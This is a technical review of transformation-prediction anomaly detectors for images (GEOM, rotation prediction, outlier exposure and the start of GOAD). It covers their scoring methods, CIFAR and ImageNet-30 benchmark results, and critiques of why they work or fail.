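# Anomaly detection by predicting transformations: GEOM, GOAD, CSI and where they fail

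## Deciding whether an input belongs when only normal examples exist

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that differ from the ordinary ones, such as a fraudulent card payment, a new computer virus or a machine part about to fail. Anomalies are rare, and the next one may look like none of the earlier ones, so people can rarely train a detector on examples of what it should catch. Ordinary examples are usually plentiful. One family of methods, which dates from 2018, changes each ordinary example in a known way, such as rotating an image by 90 degrees, and trains a neural network to identify the change. If the network does this badly on a new input, the input is more likely to be an anomaly. GEOM (2018), GOAD (2020) and CSI (2020) all build on this idea, but they differ in how they train the network and how they turn its output into a score.

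### The one-class setting

One-class detection means deciding whether an input is normal after training only on normal examples. For example, a detector trained on five thousand photographs of cars, and nothing else, has to judge whether a new picture belongs with them. A picture is normal, or in distribution, if it comes from the distribution that produced the training pictures. Otherwise, it is out of distribution.

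An ordinary two-class classifier would not solve this problem, even if the builder collected photos of horses to train it. The classifier would learn a boundary between cars and horses, and a ship could fall on either side of it.

Papers use different names for the setting in which the training set contains no anomalies. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, call it semi-supervised, whereas Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, classify it as unsupervised learning. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat this one-class problem as the extreme case of open-set recognition, in which a system learns some number of classes and must flag everything else. Hojjati and colleagues also distinguish an anomaly from an outlier.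 Among horses, a zebra is an anomaly, while a Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier because it is an unlikely horse but still a horse.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors give a number and leave the verdict to someone else. An anomaly score is a number that should be higher for anomalies; a normality score is the same with the order reversed. To get a decision, the user picks a threshold and rejects every picture whose anomaly score lies above it. A low threshold catches more of the trucks and horses but also throws out more cars. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, the paper that introduced GEOM, state the problem this way and then set the threshold aside, as most of the literature does, in order to study the ranking alone. (They call the rejection of a normal image a type-II error, which reverses the usual label.)

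The standard measure of a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs rejected as the threshold moves. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) describes the area as the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. If cars are the normal class and the test set has 1,000 pictures of cars and 9,000 of other things, there are nine million pairs, and AUROC is the share that the detector puts in the right order. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%. A figure under 50% means that the detector usually gives the car in a pair the higher anomaly score.

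AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, which makes results easy to compare across datasets. But Golan and El-Yaniv note that the area under the precision-recall curve may be the better measure when the proportion of anomalies is known.

### One class against the rest

Researchers mostly build their test problems from image-classification datasets, since the labels already exist. In the one-versus-rest protocol, a dataset with ten classes gives ten experiments. Each experiment treats one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The detector trains on the normal class's training images and is tested on the whole test set. Papers usually report the mean of the ten AUROCs as the main result.

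CIFAR-10 is the most common source. It has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel colour images, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images in each class. The car detector is one of its ten experiments. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" covers sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither class includes pickup trucks. The car detector is therefore not tested on pickup trucks, which would be the most awkward borderline case.

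CIFAR-100 groups its hundred classes into twenty superclasses, and the protocol uses the superclasses. Some of these are odd definitions of normality. "Vehicles 1" contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, while "vehicles 2" contains lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. A detector trained on "vehicles 1" should accept bicycles and trains but reject streetcars.

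The third benchmark, ImageNet-30, comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They chose thirty classes of larger photographs with no obvious overlap, such as ambulances, banjos and volcanoes. Each class has 1,300 training images and 100 test images. Half the test images were new, because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses the one-versus-rest protocol, running the ten CIFAR-10 problems and the twenty CIFAR-100 problems with ten random seeds for each normal class. But real normal data seldom consist of a single category, so *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025), a paper on time series, also tests the reverse setting, where all classes but one are normal, and argues that this is closer to practice. The choice of setting affects the ranking of methods, since the strongest detector under one-versus-rest fell more than six AUROC points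 behind the paper's own method in the reverse setting.

### What came before

The classic method is the one-class support vector machine (Schölkopf et al., 2001, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*), which fits a function that is positive on a region holding most of the data and negative elsewhere. It uses a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs, to map the training examples into a feature space, then finds the plane that best separates them from the origin. A parameter ν caps the fraction of training examples allowed on the wrong side. A related method, support vector data description (SVDD), draws the smallest sphere around most of the data instead, and with the usual Gaussian kernel the two are equivalent. Neither method learns its features. On raw pixels, two pictures are similar if their colours match at each position, which has little to do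 with whether both show a car.

A second line of work scores inputs by reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. If it has trained only on cars, it should reconstruct cars well and horses badly, so the squared difference between input and output can serve as an anomaly score. The width of the middle layer is hard to choose, because a network that doesn't compress can copy any image, including horses, while one that compresses every image to the same value can at best return the average image.

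A deeper problem is that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from the training data, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Principal component analysis keeps a few directions of variation, the columns of a matrix V, and reconstructs a centred data point x as xVVᵀ. Adding any vector cVᵀ, which lies along the kept directions, gives a new point that is its own reconstruction, because VᵀV is the identity matrix. Its error is therefore zero, however large c is. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum spans the same directions, so it has the same flaw. For non-linear autoencoders, the evidence is a proof on a toy dataset and experiments on tabular and image data. An input can therefore be very unlike the cars and still get a perfect score, provided that it differs from them in the directions in which cars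 already differ from one another.

In *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tried to train a network directly for anomaly detection. Their method, Deep SVDD, keeps the sphere but learns the feature space. The simpler version trains a network φ to minimise the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the training images, where c is a fixed centre, plus a penalty on large weights. The same squared distance is the anomaly score at test time. Pulling all the cars towards one point should force the network to learn features that cars share, so other things should land further out.

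A much easier way for a network to bring the loss down is to ignore its input and always output c, which makes the average distance zero. Every picture then gets the same score, and AUROC drops to 50%. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and show several ways it can happen. If the centre is free to move, setting all the weights to zero is enough. If the layers have bias terms (constants added whatever the input), the biases alone can produce c. Bounded activation functions can saturate and so act like a bias. To prevent collapse, they fix the centre at the mean of the untrained network's outputs, remove all biases and use unbounded activations. Salehi and colleagues report that it still occurs if training runs long enough. Collapse happens because the training data carry only one label, so always answering "car" is correct for every training example.

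None of these methods did well on one-class CIFAR-10. The table also includes AnoGAN, which searches for the image closest to the input that a generative network can produce, then measures the reconstruction error.

| Detector | AUROC with cars as normal (%) | Mean over ten classes (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, raw pixels | 40.9 | 58.8 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| One-class SVM, raw pixels, best settings picked in hindsight | 51.3 | 62.0 | Golan and El-Yaniv |
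| One-class SVM after principal component analysis | 63.8 | 64.8 | Ruff and colleagues |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 57.4 | 59.4 | Ruff and colleagues |
| AnoGAN | 54.7 | 61.8 | Ruff and colleagues |
| Deep SVDD | 65.9 | 64.8 | Ruff and colleagues |

Later papers, such as *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), tend to quote 58.8% for the one-class SVM and 64.8% for Deep SVDD, which suggests a gain of six points from deep learning. The table makes that gain look doubtful. The SVM's result on cars varies by 23 points with preprocessing and tuning, and the two methods tie on average in the Deep SVDD paper itself, although the SVM was helped there by tuning on a small sample of test images. The paper also notes that the pixel-based methods win on trucks, whose pictures mostly divide into street below and sky above, and on deer and frogs, whose pictures share an overall colour. It seems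 fair to conclude that these methods were largely scoring backgrounds and palettes, so a better detector needed features related to the object.

### Learning features from rotations

One source of such features is a self-supervised task, a training task whose labels come from the data themselves. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) proposed a simple one in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to predict which of the four rotations had been applied to each copy.

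The network ends with a softmax, which turns its outputs into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss for an image is the negative log of the probability the network gave to the true rotation, averaged over the image's four copies. A network that ignored its input could do no better than giving each rotation 25%, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, so the constant output that ruins Deep SVDD is a poor solution here.

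Gidaris and colleagues argue that predicting rotations teaches a network about objects because nobody can tell which way up a picture is without some idea of what it shows. To see that a car is upside down, for example, it helps to know where wheels go. Quarter-turns also have a practical advantage over resizing because they need only flips and transpositions of the pixel grid, which leave no low-level traces that a network could use to identify the rotation without recognizing the object. The task does rely on photographers holding their cameras upright, and it fails for pictures that show only round objects, where the four rotated copies look alike.

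The learned features were useful for recognising objects. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network on rotations without class labels, froze its first two blocks, then trained only a third block with labels. This network classified objects with 91.16% accuracy, compared with 92.80% for the same architecture trained entirely with labels and 72.50% when the frozen blocks had random weights. Features from the last layers were much less useful for classifying objects, probably because those layers had specialised in rotation.

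### The bet

Gidaris and colleagues were not working on anomaly detection, but Golan and El-Yaniv published their detector in the same year, with a larger set of transformations and a score that combines the softmax outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues later pointed out that the two lines of work were related. Applied to the running example, the method trains a network to identify rotations of cars, then rotates a new picture four ways and checks how much probability the network gives to the correct answers. High probabilities count as a sign that the picture is normal.

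This only works if the network's ability to identify transformations, learned on normal data, does not carry over to anomalies. That assumption is unproven. Golan and El-Yaniv speculate that detection should improve as the classifier gets worse at identifying the transformations applied to anomalous images, and they end by calling for a theory to support the practice.

Bergman and Hoshen explain why training does not guarantee that the classifier will be unsure about an anomaly's rotation. In a classifier trained on cars, X₁ to X₄ are the sets of car pictures at each of the four rotations. If all rotations are equally common, the correct probability that a picture z has undergone rotation m is P(z ∈ Xₘ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four sets. This is well defined for a turned car. A turned horse belongs to none of the four sets, so every term should be zero and the formula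 becomes zero over zero. The softmax has no output for "none of these", so it must still produce four numbers that add up to 1. Training does not constrain those numbers for horses. They might be spread evenly, which would expose the horse, or they might strongly favour the right rotation. Bergman and Hoshen therefore expect the score to vary a great deal from one anomaly to the next.

Rotation prediction became popular because the features a network learns from it are useful well beyond the original task, which is somewhat at odds with using it to detect anomalies. Cues such as "sky at the top" or "legs at the bottom" hold for many kinds of picture. A network trained on cars that relied on the sky could orient a truck or a horse just as well, and would classify both as normal. One has to hope that a network trained only on cars relies on wheels and windscreens instead.

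The approach works surprisingly well on the benchmarks, but unevenly across classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used a plain four-rotation network as a detector, adding up the probabilities it gave to the four correct rotations. It reached 94.5% AUROC with cars as the normal class, compared with 65.9% for Deep SVDD, but only 70.0% with cats. Its mean over the ten classes was 83.3%.

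## Training a classifier to recognise transformations and scoring with it

The plain rotation detector has four classes and GEOM has 72. GEOM can also compare the network's whole output with the outputs that normal pictures usually produce. A year after GEOM, Hendrycks and colleagues restructured the task and got better results with half as many transformations.

### GEOM step by step

Each of GEOM's transformations is a flip, then a shift, then a rotation. The flip either mirrors the picture left to right or leaves it alone, which gives 2 options. The shift moves the picture up, down or neither, and left, right or neither, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 options. Each move is a quarter of the picture's height or width, which is 8 pixels on CIFAR-10. The rotation turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives 4 options. Every combination is its own class, so there are 2 × 9 × 4 = 72 classes,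 including one for the unchanged picture.

Shifting an image leaves a gap at its edge, which GEOM fills with a reflection of the neighbouring pixels. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of a similar detector pointed out that a strip of zeros would reveal the shift in any picture, normal or not, so the network could identify the shift without learning anything about the object.

With cars as the normal class, the procedure is as follows:

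1. Apply all 72 transformations to each of the 5,000 training pictures and label every copy with the number of its transformation. This gives 360,000 labelled pictures.
2. Train an image classifier with 72 outputs on them, using the same loss as in rotation prediction, which is known as cross-entropy.
3. Apply all 72 transformations to the new picture and run the classifier on each copy. The result is 72 lists of 72 probabilities.
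4. Combine the lists into one normality score.

Golan and El-Yaniv used a small Wide Residual Network, a standard type of image classifier. They trained it for only three passes over the enlarged set because each pass is 72 times as long as one over the original pictures. They chose the network's size before running any experiments, and a larger one later did better on CIFAR-10. The method is easy to implement, but scoring one picture takes 72 runs of the network.

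### The mean probability of the correct transformation

The simpler score uses one number from each list. If Tⱼ(x) is the picture x after transformation j, and y(Tⱼ(x)) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for it, then with k transformations

simple score(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ [y(Tⱼ(x))]ⱼ

This normality score is the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

Adding up the negative logs of the same probabilities instead gives an anomaly score. The table shows both calculations for a detector with four rotations, using invented numbers for a car and a horse.

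| Rotation applied | Car: probability of the correct rotation | Car: negative log | Horse: probability of the correct rotation | Horse: negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.96 | 0.041 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| 90° | 0.93 | 0.073 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| 180° | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| 270° | 0.92 | 0.083 | 0.35 | 1.050 |
| Combined | mean 0.94 | sum 0.248 | mean 0.45 | sum 3.614 |

Both scores rank the horse as more anomalous, but they can disagree on other pictures. Suppose a third picture gets 0.99 for three of the rotations and 0.01 for the fourth. Its mean is 0.745, well above the horse's, which makes it more normal than the horse, but its summed negative log is 4.64, which makes it more anomalous. The scores disagree because a single confident mistake raises the summed negative log sharply, while any one transformation can lower the mean by at most 1/k.

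### The Dirichlet score

GEOM's main score uses all 72 probabilities in each list. It measures how likely each list would be for a normal picture, based on the lists that the training pictures produced for the same transformation.

This needs a probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Golan and El-Yaniv chose the Dirichlet distribution, a common choice for such data. It has one positive parameter αⱼ for each entry, and the density of a list y is proportional to the product of yⱼ^(αⱼ − 1) over all the entries. GEOM fits a separate set of parameters for each transformation i. Taking logs, adding over the transformations and dropping the constants that are the same for every picture gives

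Dirichlet score(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) log [y(Tᵢ(x))]ⱼ

Adding the logs treats the 72 lists as independent. Golan and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is usually wrong, since all the lists come from the same picture.

The fitting happens once, after training. For each transformation, GEOM runs the network on that version of every training picture and averages the log of each entry, which gives 72 averages l̄ⱼ. It starts from a guess proportional to the average list and then repeats the update

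αⱼ ← Ψ⁻¹(Ψ(Σₘ αₘ) + l̄ⱼ)

until the values settle. Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function, and GEOM inverts it numerically with five Newton steps. At the end, the log-probabilities that the distribution predicts match the averages that the network produced. Golan and El-Yaniv note that fitting on separate images might work better. This seems likely, because a network tends to be more confident on its own training pictures than on new ones.

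Suppose the fit gives α = (5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) for unrotated cars in the four-rotation detector. The score then weights the log-probability of the correct rotation by 4 and that of each wrong rotation by −0.7. Logs of probabilities are negative, so the negative weight makes the score rise as a wrong rotation's probability approaches zero. If the network gives 0.96 to the correct rotation and splits the rest evenly, these probabilities add 8.90 to the score. If it gives 0.70, they add 3.41. About three quarters of the difference comes from the wrong rotations, which the simple score ignores.

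The Dirichlet score can also allow for the network's mistakes on normal pictures. If normal objects look the same after a flip, the network will split its probability between the flipped and unflipped classes. The simple score penalises this split, but the Dirichlet score treats an even split as normal because the fitted parameters for both classes will be well above 1.

### GEOM's results

Golan and El-Yaniv tested GEOM on four datasets. Two are new to this report: Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and CatsVsDogs, which has colour photographs resized to 64 by 64 pixels. The table compares GEOM's mean AUROC with that of the best older method in the same paper. The SVMs' settings were picked in hindsight, which gave them an advantage.

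| Dataset | Best older method | Its AUROC (%) | GEOM's AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep SVDD | 64.8 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | One-class SVM on autoencoder features | 63.1 | 78.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | One-class SVM on raw pixels | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| CatsVsDogs | One-class SVM on autoencoder features | 52.5 | 88.8 |

The 32% gain that the paper reports on CIFAR-10 is relative to the older figure; the absolute gain is 21 points. GEOM's advantage is largest on CatsVsDogs, where every older method was close to chance, probably because the two classes have similar colours and backgrounds. The advantage nearly disappears on Fashion-MNIST, where the objects are centred on a blank background and methods that use raw pixels already work well. It also disappears for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, where GEOM scored 74.7% and an SVM on autoencoder features scored 74.9%. On several CIFAR-100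 superclasses, such as insects, GEOM scored well below its mean.

GEOM looks weaker when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. With normal images as the class to find, a random ranking on CIFAR-10 would score about 10%, and GEOM averaged 52.7%. It reached 78.7% for cars but only 33.2% for cats. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM on autoencoder features scored 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for GEOM.

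Researchers disagree about whether the simple score does almost as well as the Dirichlet score. Golan and El-Yaniv used the simple score in early experiments and describe it as only slightly worse. Bergman and Hoshen ran GEOM's code without the Dirichlet step and got 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST, which are 4.4 and 13.7 points lower than with it. They had first reproduced the published figures with that step included, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the drop.

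The losses varied widely by class. Cars fell from 95.7% to 83.0%, while aeroplanes and birds improved slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, sandals fell from 93.4% to 58.0%, with a spread of 29.4 points between runs. The large spreads suggest that three passes of training sometimes leave the network in a poor state, and that the fitted parameters compensate for it. The symmetry of some clothes seems a less likely explanation. The simple score does penalise a network that can't tell a shirt from its mirror image, but trousers are also highly symmetrical, and they scored 99.5% without the Dirichlet step. Whatever the cause, the Dirichlet step is worth including when all 72 classes are used.

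### One output layer for each kind of change

GEOM's single output layer treats "turned by 90 degrees and shifted left" and "turned by 90 degrees and shifted right" as unrelated classes, although they share a rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use three output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. One head predicts the rotation, one the vertical shift and one the horizontal shift. With four rotations and shifts of 0 or 8 pixels either way, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, but the network needs only 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 outputs. Flips are no longer predicted and only add variety to the training images.

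To score a picture, the detector applies all 36 combinations and adds up the probabilities that each head gives to its correct answer, with no Dirichlet step. The maximum is 108, reached when all three heads give the correct answer a probability of 1 for every combination. The paper calls this sum an anomaly score, but it is higher for normal pictures, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the sign.

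This detector averaged 90.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.3% for the same type of network trained on rotations alone. Adding shifts helped most on classes where rotation had been weak. Deer rose from 77.2% to 92.7% and cats from 70.0% to 80.9%, while cars, already at 94.5%, gained 2.4 points. The detector also beat GEOM, for which the paper lists 82.3% instead of the published 86.0%. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate heads, because the detector used a deeper network than GEOM and a different set of transformations.

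ImageNet-30 was harder. A network trained only on rotations reached 65.3%, and Hendrycks and colleagues raised this to 85.7% with three additions:

| What the network has | AUROC on ImageNet-30 (%) |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 65.3 |
| Rotation and shifts | 77.9 |
| Rotation and self-attention | 81.6 |
| Rotation, shifts and self-attention | 84.8 |
| All of these, and detecting whether the image was resized | 85.7 |

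Hendrycks and colleagues added self-attention, a component that lets a network relate distant parts of an image, to help the network learn shapes. This improved the result by 16.3 points, more than the shifts did, without changing the task. Replacing the network with another design, a Wide RevNet, raised the rotation-only result to 77.5%. The design of the network therefore mattered about as much as the choice of transformations, so it is risky to compare detectors that use different networks.

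### Adding the task to a labelled classifier

The same approach can help when the normal data have class labels. An ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier gives a crude anomaly score, since its highest class probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar images. Golan and El-Yaniv added a second head to such a classifier to identify GEOM's transformations. They trained both heads but scored new images with only the transformation head, using the simple score. When the anomalies were shrunken ImageNet pictures, this reached 95.7% AUROC, compared with 92.1% for ODIN, a detector that slightly perturbs each input to make the class probabilities more informative.

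Hendrycks and colleagues kept both heads for scoring. During training, they added the loss for recognising four rotations to the usual classification loss. At test time, they combined the average rotation loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities and a uniform distribution. The printed formula adds the two terms, but one of them needs a minus sign, because a high divergence means a confident classification and should count as evidence that the image is normal, while a high rotation loss should count as evidence against it.

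They tested the classifier on eight kinds of anomaly, from random noise to photographs of scenes. The mean AUROC rose from 91.4%, for the highest class probability alone, to 96.2%. The gain was large for textures (87.9% to 97.4%) and smaller for CIFAR-100 pictures (87.2% to 90.9%), which are the most similar to the training data. A stricter measure is the share of normal images that a detector rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. On average this fell from 28.7% to 16.0%, but on CIFAR-100 it hardly moved, from 45.9% to 44.9%. The rotation head helps least with the anomalies that are already hardest to catch. (The same paper found that rotation prediction also makes classifiers more resistant to adversarial inputs.)

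### Outlier exposure

Training on normal data alone leaves the network's output for a turned horse unconstrained. One remedy is to show it some pictures that are not normal and train it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed this for detectors in general. Their method adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss on normal data + λ × outlier loss on auxiliary data

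For a classifier, the outlier loss is the cross-entropy between its output and a uniform distribution, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. The researchers took the auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and removed those that also appear in CIFAR.

Outlier exposure raised the mean AUROC of a labelled CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.3% to 97.8%. The share of normal images rejected when catching 95% of anomalies fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The test anomalies differ from those used for the rotation head, so these figures don't show which method is better. Outlier exposure also helped when the test anomalies were very different from the training outliers: a classifier of house numbers, exposed to natural photographs, became better at detecting emojis. Artificial outliers were less useful. When Hendrycks,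 Mazeika and Dietterich used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies.

In the 2019 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues combined this with transformations. They trained the three heads as before on normal pictures, and to give uniform outputs on auxiliary ones. They rotated and shifted the auxiliary pictures too, so that the network could not recognise outliers by the absence of a transformation. The mean on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.1% to 95.6%, and the figure for cats rose from 80.9% to 88.1%.

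The 2019 paper also used outlier exposure to argue for self-supervision. It trained an ordinary classifier to separate normal pictures from auxiliary ones, with no transformation task, and reported 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% on ImageNet-30. The transformation detector scored higher on both without any outliers. However, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of auxiliary data and found that a standard classifier beat the specialised detectors of the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet it needed only 256 random outlier pictures to do so, and a single well-chosen one was enough for 79.3%. The 2019 baseline was therefore probably weak, and the claim that self-supervision surpasses full supervision does not hold up.

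These results depend on having auxiliary pictures that resemble the anomalies. The web collection still contains other photographs of horses after the CIFAR images are removed, so a car detector may well train on horses before being tested on them. Liznerski and colleagues found that random photographs were of little use for spotting defects in manufactured parts, and that the methods needed more of them when the normal data covered many classes. Bergman and Hoshen note that there is often no suitable collection for tabular data.

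### Why a network might fail on anomalies

None of these results explains why a network that has learned to recognise the orientation of cars should do worse on horses. Golan and El-Yaniv's intuition is that the network has to learn the geometry of the normal class to tell many transformations apart, and that some of this geometry is unique to that class.

They tested this by training a classifier on handwritten "3"s with a few transformations, then repeatedly adjusting the pixels of a "0" to raise the simple score. After 200 steps, the "0" looked like a "3". When they started from a "3", it stayed roughly the same, so the score had clearly picked up something about the shape of a "3". But the paper shows only a few examples, on digits with blank backgrounds, and the test doesn't rule out that other pictures unlike a "3" also score highly. In the same paper, a detector trained on "8"s with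 flips did poorly at rejecting "3"s, because a flipped "8" still looks like an "8".

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*, offer a different explanation, which they call inlier priority. Their detector, E3Outlier, trains a classifier on 111 transformations, including ones that cut the picture into patches and rearrange them. Unlike GEOM, it is designed to find outliers already present in its unlabelled training set, where they usually make up 5% to 25% of the pictures. They argue that because normal pictures (inliers) are far more numerous, training mostly reduces the loss on them, and outliers end up with a higher loss.

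Part of the argument is a calculation for an untrained network with one hidden layer and random weights. The size of a gradient indicates how strongly a group of pictures pushes the network to change. Wang and colleagues derive that the expected squared size is about (N_in/N_out)² times as large for the normal pictures as for the outliers, where N_in and N_out are the numbers of normal pictures and outliers. With nine normal pictures for each outlier, it is about 81 times as large. They also measured how far each training step moved the network in the direction that would most help a given picture. The average was about equal for the two groups at first, but became higher for normal pictures as training continued.

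The paper's area chair at NeurIPS (2019) recommended accepting it but thought the calculation unnecessary, since a larger group will obviously produce a larger total gradient. The area chair also saw no reason why the same priority would not arise in an autoencoder. This second objection is serious because, on CIFAR-10 with 10% outliers, E3Outlier reached 83.5% AUROC while an autoencoder reached 55.9% with the same imbalance. Training the autoencoder on the transformed copies as well did not help. The imbalance alone therefore cannot explain E3Outlier's success.

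Wang and colleagues reply that an autoencoder's target for each picture is the picture itself, so normal pictures do not all change the network's weights in the same direction. In a transformation classifier, all pictures share the same 111 labels. This explanation is plausible and persuaded one of the NeurIPS reviewers, who still suggested checking it by measuring the autoencoder's gradients. The comparison is also not quite fair, as the area chair noted, because E3Outlier used a ten-layer residual network and the autoencoder had four layers each in its encoder and decoder.

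It is also unclear how long the priority lasts. The same reviewer worried that once the network fits the normal pictures well, their individual gradients become small, and a large network may go on to fit the outliers too. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) nevertheless defines inlier priority as a lower loss on normal data throughout training. The best theoretical result so far, from Kim and Kim's *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* (2026), is narrower. They prove that, for a simple autoencoder with a fixed decoder, there is a window early in training when every normal example has a lower error than every outlier that lies far enough away. The window is longer if the normal data form tight clusters of similar size and outliers are few. The proof does not extend past this window or to transformation classifiers.

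The argument has a more basic problem in one-class detection, because the training set contains no outliers for normal pictures to take priority over. It then reduces to the claim that a network does better on the kind of data it trained on, which is what needed explaining. E3Outlier did improve on CIFAR-10 as outliers became rarer, from 79.3% with 20% outliers to 87.4% with 0.5%. Inlier priority predicts this improvement, but it would also happen if the network simply learned to recognise transformations of whatever it had seen.

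Wang and colleagues also compared the simple score with one based on entropy, which measures how spread out the network's probabilities are, regardless of which answer is correct. The entropy score did better, by up to 2.3 points. At least when outliers contaminate the training data, the network's uncertainty seems to be a better sign of an anomaly than its wrong answers.

In a third explanation, the transformed pictures stand in for anomalies. A network that separates upright cars from rotated ones learns a boundary around upright cars, and a horse may fall outside it. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, suggest this as a link between rotation prediction and outlier exposure. They also warn that a network may become too specialised in rotation for its output to be a good anomaly score.

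To check, they trained networks to recognise rotations and used the same features to score each new picture in two ways. One score used the rotation probabilities. The other ignored them and estimated how densely the training pictures' features cluster around those of the new picture.

| Dataset | Rotation probabilities, AUROC (%) | Density of features, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
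| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 94.6 |
| CatsVsDogs | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| Faces, with glasses as the anomaly | 51.4 | 77.4 |

The rotation probabilities were barely better than chance at telling faces with glasses from faces without, because glasses don't make it harder to see which way up a face is. But the features did contain information about glasses, which the density estimate could use. Sohn and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influenced each score. On cats and dogs, the rotation classifier sometimes relied on the background, such as a person's face behind the animal.

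E3Outlier's results suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues passed their network's features to an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that splits the data at random and flags points that are easy to separate. This gave an AUROC of only 64.0% on CIFAR-10, against 83.5% from the network's own probabilities. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues trained on data that contained outliers and used a different detector on the features. But their results show that good features are not enough if the scoring method does not suit them.

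## Scoring by distance to cluster centres: GOAD and the triplet-centre loss

GOAD uses the same transformations as GEOM on images, but it scores a picture by distance. Its network turns each transformed copy into a list of numbers, called features. The detector then measures how far these are from the average features of normal pictures after the same transformation. Bergman and Hoshen chose distance because GEOM's probabilities have a clear meaning only for normal pictures.

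### Where GEOM's probabilities lose their meaning

Suppose a classifier has to work out which of M transformations produced a picture z. Bayes' rule gives the probability of transformation m as

P(m | z) = P(z ∈ Xₘ) P(m) / Σⱼ P(z ∈ Xⱼ) P(j)

As before, Xₘ is the set of normal pictures after transformation m, and P(m) is the share of training copies with that transformation. GEOM applies each of the M transformations once to every training picture, so all the shares equal 1/M and cancel. This leaves the ratio that becomes zero over zero for a turned horse.

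(Strictly, Bayes' rule needs the density of z among pictures with transformation m. Bergman and Hoshen write this as the probability that z belongs to the set.)

To justify the zeros, Bergman and Hoshen assume that each transformation is one-to-one, meaning that no two pictures give the same result. A turned horse then can't coincide with a car turned by the same amount. But this only rules out the matching set, and they set the terms for the other sets to zero as well. All the terms are zero for a horse, but not for an upside-down car, because turning it by 180 degrees gives an ordinary upright car, which belongs to the set for no rotation. This exception is harmless, since the classifier will confidently predict the wrong rotation and the anomaly will be detected. GEOM's shifts are not strictly one-to-one, because they push part of the picture out of the frame, but that only matters if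 an anomaly differs from a car only in the missing strip.

The softmax can still be very confident about the horse. The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes wₘ·f(z) + bₘ for each transformation m, where f(z) is the list of features and wₘ and bₘ are the learned weights and bias. The odds of transformation m against transformation j are then exp((wₘ − wⱼ)·f(z) + bₘ − bⱼ). If the biases are zero, doubling all the features squares the odds, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and doubling them again gives 81 to 1. An unfamiliar picture with large features can therefore get a probability near 1 for one transformation, whether or not it is the correct one.

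### One centre for each transformation

Bergman and Hoshen's solution borrows from open-set recognition. They give P(z ∈ Xₘ) an explicit form that falls with distance:

P(z ∈ Xₘ) = (1/Z) exp(−‖f(z) − cₘ‖²)

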